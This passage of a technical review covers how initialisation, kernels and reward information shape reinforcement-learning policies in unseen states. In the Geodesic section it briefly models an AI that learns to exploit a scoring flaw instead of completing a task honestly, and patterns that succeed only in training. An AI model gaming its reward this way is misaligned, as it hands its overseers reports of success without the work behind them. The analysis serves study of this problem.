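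Razin and colleagues start training from K = 0. Their Proposition 1 therefore concludes that the controller's response to such a state is zero after any number of updates. The argument uses the zero start only in its last step. With any other starting matrix, it gives

$$K^{(t)}x = K^{(1)}x ,$$

so the response keeps its initial value, whatever that was. They do not state this more general version, which is an inference from their gradient formula.

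In the two-dimensional example, three starting controllers could all apply no control at (1, 0) but respond to (0, 1) with (0, 0), (0, 0.3) and (0, −1) respectively. Training visits only multiples of (1, 0), so all three receive identical updates and end with the same optimal training cost. If an episode then starts at (0, 1), the state stays there under the first controller. Under the second, its distance from the target grows by 30 per cent at every step, reaching about 14 times the original distance after ten steps. Under the third, it reaches the target in one step.

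Most unseen states are only partly perpendicular to the visited ones. At (0.6, 0.8), each controller responds to the 0.6 component as it learned to in training and to the 0.8 component as it would have before training.

The starting controller also influences which states training visits. If it responds to (1, 0) with (0, 0.5), the next state is (1, 0.5), and the updates also begin to change the response in the second direction. A different starting controller can therefore change behaviour in an unseen state by setting a different initial response there and by affecting whether training reaches nearby states.

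### Exploration without random actions

The identity system is the worst case. If the controller is initialised at zero, the system's state never leaves the span of the training initial states during training. From an unseen initial state of length 1 perpendicular to that span, the trained controller incurs an extra cost of 1 at each of the H steps.

Razin and colleagues contrast it with a "shift" system. Without control, the state moves from one coordinate axis to the next at each step and returns to the first after D steps. Training always starts on the first axis. The initial controller does nothing, so the system's own dynamics take the state through every axis.

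To measure extrapolation, they start the system on each unseen axis and take the squared length of the state one step later. They compare the average with that of a controller that solves the training start and does nothing on the other axes. For the shift system, with H a multiple of D, the ratio is at most

$$\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no extrapolation and 0 means perfect extrapolation. For D = 5, the bound is 0.64 at a horizon of 5 steps and 0.026 at a horizon of 45. The exact formula gives 0.30 and 0.012 at the same horizons.

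With the chosen step size, one update is enough to reach this result. At D = H = 5, the update cancels all the motion from the first axis, and 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent of the motion from the second, third, fourth and fifth. Later axes get smaller corrections because a control late in the episode has fewer steps left in which to reduce the cost. After this update, the controller sends the training start straight to zero. This ends the exploration of other axes that made extrapolation possible, so the controller learns nothing more about them.

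The controller is deterministic in both systems, but it extrapolates only in the one where the environment itself moves it through varied states. It can learn without trying alternative actions because the gradient is computed by differentiating through a known system. Razin and colleagues leave for future work the case of an unknown system, where an agent has to estimate the gradient from samples.

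The shift system also shows that policy gradient does not always reach the solution with the smallest parameters, whereas gradient descent from zero does in linear regression. Of the controllers that solve the training start, the smallest does nothing on the unseen axes, but policy gradient on the shift system ends at a different one.

### Random systems, a pendulum and a quadcopter

The identity and shift systems are extremes, so Razin and colleagues also analyse systems whose matrix A has random Gaussian entries. Without control, almost every such system would move a single starting state through all D directions of the state space in D steps. They prove that one update reduces the expected error on unseen starting states by a fraction of at least ηH(H − 1)/D, where η is the step size.

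The guaranteed reduction is tiny because the proof requires a step size that shrinks faster than exponentially as the horizon grows. At D = H = 5, the largest permitted step guarantees a reduction of about 1.5 parts in a hundred billion. The theorem also covers only the first update in Gaussian systems, and only the error after one step, not the cost of a whole episode.

Simulations suggest that the effect is much larger than the theorem guarantees. With D = H = 5 and 100,000 updates, policies trained on the identity system did not extrapolate, while those trained on the shift and random systems extrapolated substantially but imperfectly. Extrapolation was often worse in random systems than in the shift system, which the theory does not explain. Extending the horizon to 8 steps improved extrapolation, but training became unstable at much longer horizons.

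Two further tests used a small neural network instead of the linear controller. In the first, the network was trained to balance a pendulum upright from two starts, each about 29 degrees from upright. It then brought the pendulum to within about 2.5 degrees of upright from five unseen starts, including one hanging straight down. An untrained network applies almost no torque, so early in training the pendulum falls and swings through lower positions.

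Razin and colleagues also trained a pendulum controller with an extra objective that rewarded failure from the unseen starts. It balanced the pendulum from the training starts as well as a controller trained without the extra objective, but left the pendulum hanging down when it began from an unseen start. A controller can therefore do well on the original training objective and still fail from unseen starts, but gradient descent on that objective alone did not find such a controller.

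The quadcopter results are more mixed. The target height was 1, the training starts were at heights between 0.75 and 1.25, and the five unseen starts were all at 0.5. From three unseen starts, the quadcopter finished within 0.04 of the target height. From another it reached 0.88, and from the last it ended at 0.5, steeply tilted and falling fast. Extrapolation got worse with distance from the training starts. In a separate run with additional starts at 0.25, the quadcopter finished those episodes at heights between 0.7 and 1.14.

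In another quadcopter test, the unseen starts were up to 1.25 from the centre horizontally, while the training starts were at most 0.5 away. All five runs ended within 0.2 of the target, although some were still moving or tilted. A falling quadcopter does not drift sideways, so visits to these positions during early training cannot easily explain this success. Razin and colleagues conclude that nonlinear systems need a better measure of exploration. The network probably also generalised some of what it learned to positions the quadcopter had not visited.

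### How a neural network carries updates to unseen states

The linear argument extends approximately to neural networks. Let f(x) be one output of the network at state x, such as the gap between the logits of two actions. If training changes the parameters θ only slightly, then

$$f_t(x)\approx f_0(x)+\nabla_\theta f_0(x)\cdot(\theta_t-\theta_0).$$

Each update moves the parameters along the gradients $\nabla_\theta f_0(x_i)$ of the visited states $x_i$. Write $g_i(\tau)$ for the strength with which update τ pushes the output at $x_i$ up or down. Substituting these updates for the change in parameters gives

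$$f_t(x)\approx f_0(x)+\eta\sum_{\tau<t}\sum_i k(x,x_i)\,g_i(\tau),\qquad k(x,x_i)=\nabla_\theta f_0(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_0(x_i).$$

The function k is the *neural tangent kernel*, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. It measures how strongly an update that changes the output at $x_i$ also changes the output at x.

The lookup table and the linear controller are special cases for which the formula is exact. In a lookup table, k is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 if they differ. In the linear controller, k is the dot product $x^{\top}x_i$, which is 0 if the states are perpendicular.

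Suppose training covers a single state and raises its logit gap from 0 to 4.6, so the policy picks one action 99 per cent of the time. The gap in an unseen state then changes by 4.6 times the ratio $k(x,x_1)/k(x_1,x_1)$. If the unseen state also started at 50/50, the result depends only on this ratio:

| Kernel ratio | Logit gap in the unseen state | Probability of the trained action |
|---|---|---|
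| −0.5 | −2.3 | 9% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 91% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 2 | 9.2 | 99.99% |

The policy can thus be more confident in an unseen state than in the one it trained on. In the linear case, this happens when the unseen state vector points in the same direction as the training state vector but is longer.

When there are many training states, their effects on an unseen state can also cancel out. If the policy learned to go left in half the visited states and right in the other half, it keeps roughly its starting probabilities in an unseen state that resembles both groups equally. If it learned to go left in nearly all the similar states, it goes left with high probability. In the cross-shaped task of Weltevrede and colleagues, a kernel that depends mainly on background colour would generalise the same move to every position with that colour, including positions where that move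 is wrong.

Entropy in unseen states therefore stays high only if the starting policy is uncertain there and the updates from visited states are weak or cancel each other.

The main limitation is that the kernel may change during training. *Get rich quick* (2024) describes a *lazy* regime, in which a network behaves like its linear approximation, and a *rich* regime, in which the kernel changes as the network learns features. The paper reports a widespread belief that many of neural networks' successes come from a regime other than the lazy one. In the rich regime, two states that were unrelated at the start can become similar, and the starting kernel no longer predicts the final policy.

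### What an untrained network does

The formula's first term, f₀, is the starting policy. For a pretrained model, it reflects everything the model learned earlier. Random weights can also give a biased starting policy. Jang and Kim found that many untrained Atari networks picked one action almost every time.

In *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, Adamczyk (2025) observes that a network with random weights usually gives similar actions in nearby states, so an agent that moves in small steps keeps going in almost the same direction. Suppose each action is a displacement of 0.1, and moving the agent by one unit changes the network's action by at most 0.05. After ten steps, the agent has travelled about one unit and, by the paper's bound, is within 0.25 of a straight line.

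If the start state is fixed and the policy is deterministic, every episode follows the same path. Early training then updates the network only on states along that path. In other states, the policy keeps its starting behaviour except where the kernel carries over the effect of those updates.

Adamczyk compared this behaviour with an agent that draws a new random network at every step. In a simulated space with a barrier and a narrow opening, agents with a fixed network often missed the opening. Agents that redrew the network eventually wandered through it, but slowly. Keeping one network for the first part of an episode and redrawing it afterwards worked better than either method alone.

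The paper also derives a long-run distribution for the wandering agents. Its density falls as 1/r^d with distance r in d dimensions, which is too slow for the total probability to be finite, so the formula can hold only over a limited range of distances. The simulations use a toy environment without rewards, so they show how the starting policy affects coverage but not how much the effect matters after training.

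### Far from the data

The kernel formula does not determine how a network behaves as states get further from the training data. Three well-known results on supervised networks seem to conflict on this point.

Many networks use *ReLU* units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a piecewise linear function. If an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, it eventually enters a last linear piece and stays there, and from then on every logit changes at a constant rate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show that ReLU networks become linear outside the training range, so they extrapolate well mainly when the true relationship is also linear.

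Linear logits lead to extreme confidence. If the gap between two logits starts at zero and grows by 0.3 for each unit of distance, it reaches 6 after 20 units, and the softmax gives one action a probability of 99.75 per cent. That action may be a bad one, because no data from that region determined the slope. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) prove a general version of this result in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*.

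Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), by contrast, report in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* that networks' outputs often drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best single answer one could give without seeing the input.

The results are compatible because they concern inputs that differ from the training data in different ways. Scaling up an input makes the network's internal features larger, and so its logits too. A blurred or unfamiliar image may instead produce weak features, so the output depends mainly on the network's constant terms. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so an agent that plays from images cannot receive inputs of unlimited size, but a robot that reads positions and speeds can receive values well outside its training range.

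A policy whose output drifts towards a constant in unseen states can still have low entropy. For a policy that imitates demonstrations, the best constant output is the average frequency of each action, such as 70 per cent left and 30 per cent right. For a policy that maximises reward, it may be a single action, which has zero entropy. The underlying results come from supervised learning, so applying them to policies is an inference.

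### Policies that return to their starting point by design

A network's architecture can make its behaviour less arbitrary in states outside the training data. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *XQCfD*, train simulated robots first to imitate expert demonstrations and then to improve through reinforcement learning. A penalty keeps the policy close to the imitation policy, so the robot does not lose the demonstrated skill. But an ordinary network's imitation policy is arbitrary in states that the demonstrations do not cover, and the penalty can hold the robot to bad actions there. Palenicek and colleagues therefore wanted an imitation policy close to uniform over actions in those states.

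Their policy draws a number z from a Gaussian and squashes it into the permitted range of actions. The Gaussian's mean and variance are

$$\mu^{\top}\varphi(s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varphi(s)^{\top}\Sigma\,\varphi(s),$$

where φ(s) is a list of features of the state, and μ and Σ are parameters. The features are *stationary*, which means that the product $\varphi(s)^{\top}\varphi(s')$ depends only on the distance between the two states. With the usual choices it falls towards zero as the distance grows.

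Before training, μ is zero and Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Every state then has a mean of zero and the same variance, which makes the squashed action roughly uniform. Training changes μ and Σ along the features of the demonstrated states. A distant state's features are nearly perpendicular to those, so its mean and variance stay near their starting values. The geometry is the same as in Proposition 1, with a starting policy that spreads its actions widely.

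The property is exact only with infinitely many features, and Palenicek and colleagues use a finite random set. They also compute the features from the output of ordinary network layers, so a new state counts as distant only if those layers map it far from the demonstrated states.

Tests of the design covered 11 manipulation tasks, with ten random seeds each. Replacing the stationary policy with a standard network clearly hurt fine-tuning in six tasks. This result moderately supports the design, but it is only indirect evidence about unseen states because the comparison measured success during fine-tuning. In one task, the stationary policy also made the optimisation problem about 100 times better conditioned, meaning that its steepness varied less between directions. Easier optimisation could therefore account for part of the benefit.

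### How a small initial preference grows

In the models so far, the starting point matters because updates don't reach an unseen state, but it can also matter when they do. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, illustrated this in 2026 with a softmax policy that chooses among three actions in a single state.

Let actions a and b both earn a reward of 1 and action c earn 0. From the softmax gradient, each logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. The advantage of a and b is 1 minus the average reward, which equals the probability of c. The difference between the two logits, which is also the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, therefore changes at the rate

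$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}=(\pi_a-\pi_b)\,\pi_c .$$

If a starts out more likely than b, the right-hand side is positive and the ratio rises. The difference between their probabilities then stays positive, so the ratio keeps rising as long as c has any probability. Geodesic calls this "rich-get-richer" dynamics and credits the first proof to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who built similar mixtures in language models.

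The equations also show how large the effect is. Both $e^{-z_a}-e^{-z_b}$ and the sum of the three logits stay constant during training, so the initial probabilities determine the final ones. If the policy starts with probabilities of 6 per cent for a, 4 per cent for b and 90 per cent for c, then when it reaches a 99 per cent success rate, it picks a about 91.5 per cent of the time and b about 7.5 per cent. The ratio of a to b has risen from 1.5 to about 12, although the two actions always earned the same reward.

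Training amplifies the preference less when the policy is already competent. If the probabilities of a, b and c start at 54, 36 and 10 per cent, the ratio of a to b is again 1.5, but it rises to only about 2.4 by the time the success rate reaches 99 per cent. The ratio grows because the policy learns to avoid c, and a competent policy has less of this left to learn. In both cases, further training raises the ratio without limit, but ever more slowly.

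### Policies alike in training and different outside it

Geodesic then replaces the three actions with three internal patterns, such as motives, that can each produce behaviour in many states. The policy is a mixture of the patterns, and training adjusts their weights. Two patterns succeed equally often in training, and the third usually fails. Outside training, only one of the two successful patterns still succeeds.

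The reward depends only on behaviour in training, so the two patterns that succeed there receive the same reward and follow the same equation as actions a and b. In a simplified version of the example, each pattern either always succeeds or always fails. If the pattern that works everywhere starts at 6 per cent and the one that works only in training starts at 4 per cent, the trained policy succeeds 99 per cent of the time in training and about 91.5 per cent of the time outside it. Swapping the two starting weights doesn't change the training curve, but it reduces success outside training to about 7.5 per cent.

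Here, updates in visited states change behaviour in unseen ones because behaviour in both depends on the same weights. The starting weights determine the direction of the change. An observer who sees only the training rewards cannot tell the two runs apart.

The starting point has less influence when rewards differ. Geodesic gives the example of an AI that can complete a task honestly, for an average reward of 0.8, or exploit a flaw in the scoring, for a reward of 1. If the exploit starts out rare enough, the policy learns the honest solution first. With exact gradients and enough further training, it always ends up with the exploit, so a favourable starting point only delays that outcome.

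Chance also matters when the policy learns from small batches of sampled attempts. Runs that start with equal probabilities for a and b drift towards different actions, depending on which one they sample early. Larger batches and smaller steps reduce this variation. In the example with the exploit, some runs found the exploit early by luck, although following the exact gradient from the same starting points would have led to the honest solution throughout training.

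Geodesic presents these calculations as intuition and cautions that they do not prove language models behave this way. The solvable model has a single task and a few patterns with fixed behaviour, whereas training a real network can also change what each pattern does.

### Updates that preserve entropy

How much a small preference grows depends on the learning rule. Under the natural policy gradient, each logit changes at a rate equal to its action's advantage. Two equally rewarded actions have equal advantages, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. A policy that starts with probabilities of 6 and 4 per cent for two good actions and 90 per cent for a bad one reaches a 99 per cent success rate with 59.4 and 39.6 per cent for the good actions. If the good actions start with equal probabilities, they stay equal, and the policy approaches the optimal policy with the highest entropy.

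Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, prove a related result for problems with many states. An *actor-critic* method trains a policy, the actor, alongside a critic. Their version uses no entropy bonus or deliberate exploration and learns from one long run without resets. They show that it finds an optimal policy and is biased towards optimal policies with high entropy.

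This does not contradict the rich-get-richer proof, because Hu and colleagues update the actor by mirror descent rather than by the plain softmax gradient. For a lookup table, mirror descent matches the natural gradient. Their result also assumes that the environment and the logits are linear functions of known features. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports another balanced outcome in a theoretical model, where reinforcement learning spreads probability across different answers.

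The preference for high entropy also affects how many states remain unseen. Hu and colleagues prove that it makes the policy explore the state space well enough for learning to reach an optimal policy with high probability. In earlier analyses, researchers had to assume such coverage. But a policy that settles on one of several equally good routes stops collecting data on the others.

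## Information theory: how much reward can tell a policy about what to do

Information theory measures, in bits, how much a policy could learn from its training data, regardless of the learning rule. Its main tool is *mutual information*, I(X;Y), the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero if X and Y are independent, and for discrete variables it cannot exceed the entropy of either one.

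### What an action reveals about the return

Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, apply mutual information to *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which actions led to an outcome. For an action A, a state S and the return Z that follows, their measure is

$$I(A;Z|S)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(Z|s,a)\,\|\,p(Z|s)\big)\Big].$$

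The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, $D_{KL}$, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero if they are the same. Here it compares the distribution of returns after one action with the distribution after the policy's usual mix of actions.

The standard definition of conditional mutual information gives a ceiling for each state:

$$I(A;Z|S{=}s)=H(A|S{=}s)-H(A|Z,S{=}s)\;\le\;H(A|S{=}s).$$

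An action therefore cannot carry more information about the return than the action entropy in that state. Suppose the soda-can robot's return always reveals whether it searched or recharged. If it chooses each action half the time, a return carries 1 bit about the action. If it searches 99 per cent of the time, a return carries 0.014 bits after searching and 6.6 bits after recharging. The average is 0.08 bits, most of which comes from the rare recharging.

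If the robot always searches, the information is zero, because there are no returns from other actions to compare with. The robot can still learn what return searching gives, but it learns nothing about recharging unless the learning rule assumes some link between the two.

A policy with high action entropy can still get little information from rewards. Arumugam and colleagues describe a policy that moves at random through a large grid where only the goal gives a reward. It hardly ever reaches the goal, so almost every action leads to a return of zero. Adding the same constant to every reward would give the agent a reward at every step, but it would not help the agent tell good actions from bad ones, at least in episodes of fixed length. A reward that rises as the agent gets closer to the goal would help, because individual moves would then change the return.

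They call a problem *information-sparse* if I(A;Z|S) is at most a small constant ε for every policy that learning could start from. The label therefore depends on which starting policies are allowed. If every one of them takes a single fixed action in each state, the problem is information-sparse whatever its rewards. If even one of them takes informative actions, the problem is not information-sparse, even if training later produces a near-deterministic policy whose actions carry almost no information.

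The amount of information the return carries about the action also doesn't determine the size of the learning signal. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 5 and another gives 0 or 10 with equal probability. The return identifies which action the agent took, so under a 50/50 policy it carries 1 bit about each choice. But both actions have an advantage of zero, so the expected policy gradient is zero. Without noise, a tiny difference in reward can carry as many bits as a large one.

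Another of their measures uses the *hindsight* probability that the agent took an action, given the return it received. If a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the return identifies which one it took, the hindsight probability of that action is 1. This is twice the original probability, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 1 bit. If the policy already gives the action a probability of 1, the hindsight probability is also 1 and the measure is zero. Arumugam and colleagues leave open how to build such measures into a learning algorithm.

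### How many bits an episode's reward carries

A similar ceiling applies to a whole episode. Its actions together cannot carry more information about the return than the return's own entropy. If the only reward is a pass or a fail, and the policy passes with probability p, the entropy is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy of a pass-or-fail reward is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50 per cent, 0.08 bits at 1 per cent and 0.011 bits at 0.1 per cent. It is also 0.08 bits at 99 per cent and 0.011 bits at 99.9 per cent, because success is then almost certain.

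*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) reports that the rewards from eight attempts at the same task carry 1.00 bit of information per attempt if four pass, 0.81 if two pass and 0.54 if one passes. The paper distinguishes this information from the part that becomes an optimisation signal. Many training methods for language models compare each attempt with the average of its group, so a group of eight failures produces no update. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, about 92 per cent of groups contain only failures.

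Action entropy also limits how much information the reward can carry when the environment is deterministic and the start is fixed, because the policy's choices are then the only source of variation. In the maze with ten forks, a 50/50 policy has 10 bits of entropy over routes. A 99/1 policy has about 0.8 bits, so even a detailed score for each route could carry no more than 0.8 bits per episode on average. The reward can also carry far less than the limit. If only one of the 1,024 routes earns a reward, the reward carries about 0.011 bits per episode under the 50/50 policy.

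### The comparison with pretraining

Before reinforcement learning, language models usually go through *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares the two stages.

Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so a model can gain at most about 16 bits per token early in pretraining. It gains less as it gets better at predicting the next token, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of training. In reinforcement learning on long reasoning tasks, the model may generate more than 10,000 tokens before it receives one pass/fail reward, which carries at most one bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that need a million tokens, the figure is less than 0.000001.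 Ord estimates that a model gains between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

Ord stresses that these are upper limits. A model may not extract all the available information, partial credit can raise the limit, and some bits matter much more than others. For example, knowing whether an attempt at a task succeeded is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is of little use for most tasks. Ord hypothesizes that the shortage of bits mainly limits breadth, so reinforcement learning could produce great skill on the trained tasks but few improvements elsewhere.

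*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) disputes the conclusion drawn from this accounting. Language models often improve substantially within tens to thousands of reinforcement learning steps, which is hard to explain if only the number of bits matters. The essay speculates that this happens because all the bits in the reward concern the task, whereas most of the bits in text prediction do not. It cites the observation that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives feedback on every token.

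However, the essay accepts the count itself. It argues that reinforcement learning can solve tasks that need only a few bits of change from the pretrained model, but cannot teach something like a language from scratch. On this view, most of the final policy comes from the pretrained model.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that reinforcement learning can improve a language model with a very small change. They froze a model with 7.6 billion parameters and trained only 13 added numbers, which take up 208 bits. Reinforcement learning on 7,500 mathematical word problems raised accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, while supervised training of the same 13 numbers on written solutions reached 83 per cent. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95 per cent and supervised training 84 per cent.

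Morris and colleagues calculate that k attempts at a problem provide k times the reward's entropy, or at most k bits if the reward is pass/fail. Their training run made about 90,000 attempts, so the rewards could have carried up to about 90,000 bits, far more than the 13 numbers could store. They suggest that reward separates the useful features of an answer from incidental ones, while a model that imitates solutions has to learn both.

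The size of the improvement is uncertain. The same paper reports 88.2 per cent for the untrained model in another experiment on the same type of problem, so some of the 15-point gain may reflect the evaluation method. Morris and colleagues also mention that this model family may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, the task would be an even clearer case of a small change to existing knowledge.

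The number of bits a reward can provide also depends on its design. *SRPO* (2026) says that a single reward at the end of an episode carries at most a fixed number of bits, while the maximum for feedback on every token grows in proportion to the episode's length. It also says that methods with token-level feedback need 10 to 100 times fewer gradient steps to match reinforcement learning with sparse rewards. But more feedback does not necessarily provide more useful information, as the constant added to every reward in the grid example shows.

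Counting only rewards also leaves out what an agent learns from observing its environment. A robot that maps a building learns where the doors are, even if it never receives a reward. A policy gradient method that doesn't build such a map would discard that information.

### How many bits an unseen state needs

More reward on familiar states may not help a policy in unfamiliar ones. To illustrate why (this is not a published theorem), suppose a policy has four actions and there are 100 unseen states, each with one correct action. Specifying one of four actions takes 2 bits, so specifying the correct action in all 100 states takes 200. The policy could assign actions to those states in 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, ways without changing its behaviour in training.

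If the correct actions in the unseen states are unrelated to the visited states, training supplies none of these 200 bits, even after a million episodes with an informative reward. A policy that picks arbitrary actions in the unseen states would be right in about 25 of them on average, whether or not training had made it near-deterministic in the visited ones.

An architecture can reduce the number of bits needed by making the network respond the same way in different states. If it responds the same way in all 100 states, and the same action is correct in all of them, 2 bits are enough. If the states fall into four groups with one correct action each, 8 bits are enough. Training can supply those bits when the visited states belong to the same groups.

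A good initialisation also reduces the number of bits needed. If a pretrained model gives each correct action a probability of 90 per cent, specifying all 100 actions takes only about 15 bits. If it gives each of them a probability of 1 per cent, specifying them takes 664 bits, which is more than it would take starting from a uniform policy.

A policy's action entropy in the unseen states does not measure how much information it lacks. A uniform policy has 2 bits of entropy in each of the 100 states, and the total equals the 200 bits of information it lacks. But a policy with large, arbitrary logit gaps in those states can have almost no entropy and still lack all 200 bits.

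### Initialisation as a prior

In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* is a probability distribution over possible answers before seeing the data. If we treat initialisation as a prior over policies, we can calculate how much it should matter.

A *PAC-Bayes bound* uses such a prior to limit the gap between performance in training and in new environments. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2021) apply one to robot control in *PAC-Bayes Control*. Someone chooses a prior P₀ over policies before seeing the training environments, and training then produces another distribution, P. If each episode's cost lies between 0 and 1, and the N training environments are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

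$$C(P)\;\le\;\hat C(P)+\sqrt{\frac{D_{KL}(P\|P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here $\hat C(P)$ is the average training cost and $C(P)$ is the expected cost in new environments from the same distribution. The guarantee weakens as training moves the policy distribution further from the prior.

With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the square-root term is 0.07 if training changes nothing. In the 100-state example, a single policy that specifies every action diverges from a uniform prior by 200 bits, or about 139 nats, which raises the term to 0.27. If the prior is instead the pretrained model's 90 per cent probabilities, the correct policy diverges from it by about 15 bits, and the term is 0.10.

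The bound does not depend on the action entropy of the individual policies. All the policies in P₀ could be deterministic, as long as the distribution gives weight to many different ones. The bound also concerns average cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still fail badly in a rare state. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a policy far from the prior may still generalise well.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, study an idealised learner that keeps a whole distribution over policies. After n episodes, it gives the parameters w a weight proportional to

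$$e^{-nG_n(w)}\,\varphi(w),$$

where φ is the prior and $G_n$ is the estimated *regret*, the amount by which a policy's expected return falls short of the best possible. They derive a formula for the *free energy* of a region U around a local minimum w₀ of the regret:

$$F_n(U)=nG_n(w_0)+\lambda(U)\log n+o_P(\log n).$$

The learner gives more weight to regions with lower free energy. The coefficient λ measures complexity and is lower when more of the nearby parameter settings do almost equally well. The final term covers everything that grows more slowly than log n, including the prior's effect, which does not depend on n.

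The formula predicts that learning starts with simple policies and later switches to more complex ones with less regret. Suppose a complex policy has 0.05 less regret than a simple one, but its λ is higher by 5. If we ignore the smaller terms, the learner switches after about 650 episodes. A prior that favours the simple policy by a factor of 1,000 delays the switch to about 810 episodes but does not prevent it.

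The prior has a more lasting effect when two policies differ only in unseen states, because no amount of data from visited states can distinguish them. In a lookup table whose prior treats each state independently, the final distribution over the logits of unvisited states is still the prior. This is an inference from the formulas of Elliott and colleagues.

The idealised learner differs from ordinary gradient descent, and Elliott and colleagues say the relation between the two has yet to be worked out formally. Their theorem also depends on an assumption about returns, which holds, for example, when transitions are deterministic and the model contains an optimal policy.

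They tested the predicted stages by training a neural network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. In one run, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and equally likely to be anywhere in the grid in the others. The policy first moved up or left with equal probability. It then moved deterministically towards the top-left region, passing through the cheese when it could, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Regret fell sharply at each change, while estimated complexity rose.

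These stages also show that complexity and action entropy measure different things. Both later policies were deterministic, but heading straight for the cheese requires more information about its position. In the last stage, the complexity estimate gradually fell even though behaviour barely changed.

### Certainty is not the same as rigidity

A policy can be certain in every state and still respond differently to each one. The mutual information between states and actions captures this:

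$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A|S).$$

H(A) is the entropy of the policy's overall action frequencies, and H(A|S) is the entropy of its actions in each state, averaged over states. Suppose the soda-can robot's battery is high half the time and low the other half, and the robot either searches or waits.

| Policy | $H(A)$ | $H(A\mid S)$ | $I(S;A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always search | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin in both states | 1 | 1 | 0 |
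| Search at high battery, wait at low | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Do the same with 99% probability | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Always searching and matching the action to the battery level both have zero action entropy, but only the latter uses the state.

This difference was central to an online exchange about entropy collapse. One participant compared a low-entropy policy to a teacher who answers every question authoritatively, even when the answer is false. Another replied that a teacher who did so exactly when appropriate could have zero entropy and still be flexible. The first participant called such a teacher adapted but not adaptable. If the same behaviour began to have different consequences, she would be slow to change because she rarely tried anything else.

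The other participant agreed that low entropy usually means little learning in reinforcement learning, but pointed out that this assumes random exploration. A learner that plans its experiments can explore without acting at random.

The two sides were talking about different quantities. I(S;A) measures how much the current policy's actions depend on the state, while I(A;Z|S) measures how much knowing its action in a given state tells you about the consequences. A deterministic policy can have the largest I(S;A) possible for its action frequencies and still have an I(A;Z|S) of zero. Such a policy can act appropriately in every familiar state, yet if the rewards change, it has no way to compare its actions with alternatives.

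A high I(S;A) does not guarantee good behaviour in unseen states, because the policy may respond to the wrong features, such as the background colour in Weltevrede and colleagues' cross-shaped task. The measure also depends on which states the policy visits. If the robot's battery never runs low, I(S;A) is zero for every deterministic policy, even one that would respond correctly to a low battery.

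### Policies that pay for information

If policies fail because they respond to irrelevant details, charging them for using information about the state might help. Arumugam and colleagues describe a line of work on *bounded rationality* that views a policy as a communication channel from states to actions, with a cost for using the channel. A simple version of the objective is

$$\text{expected return}\;-\;\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\rho\big)\Big],$$

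where ρ is a default distribution over actions that does not depend on the state, and β is the price of information.

If ρ is uniform, this is the ordinary entropy bonus apart from a constant. If ρ is the policy's own overall action frequencies, the penalty is exactly βI(S;A). With two actions available, the always-searching robot is penalized for 1 bit per step under a uniform default, but not at all when the default is its own action frequencies. Penalizing information about the state can therefore favour a policy with zero action entropy.

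With an *information bottleneck*, part of the network compresses the observation into a code, the policy chooses its action from that code, and training penalises the number of bits the code carries about the observation. The penalty favours codes that leave out details that do not help to earn reward. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (Igl and colleagues, 2019) combined a bottleneck with a method that adds noise selectively during training. The combination outperformed earlier methods on CoinRun, a platform game that tests agents on unseen levels.

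The penalty does not always favour the features that generalise. In the cross-shaped task, the optimal policy needs 2 bits to choose among four directions if all four training contexts are equally common. It can get those 2 bits from its position or from the background colour. The bottleneck penalises both equally, so it does not favour either.

*Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) charges only for information that the agent could not have predicted. The agent learns a model that predicts its next code from its current code and action. The cost at each step is

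$$\log \phi(z_{t+1}|s_{t+1})-\log m(z_{t+1}|z_t,a_t),$$

where φ produces the code from the observation and m predicts it without the observation. If the prediction is accurate, the policy needs little new information and can tolerate missing observations better.

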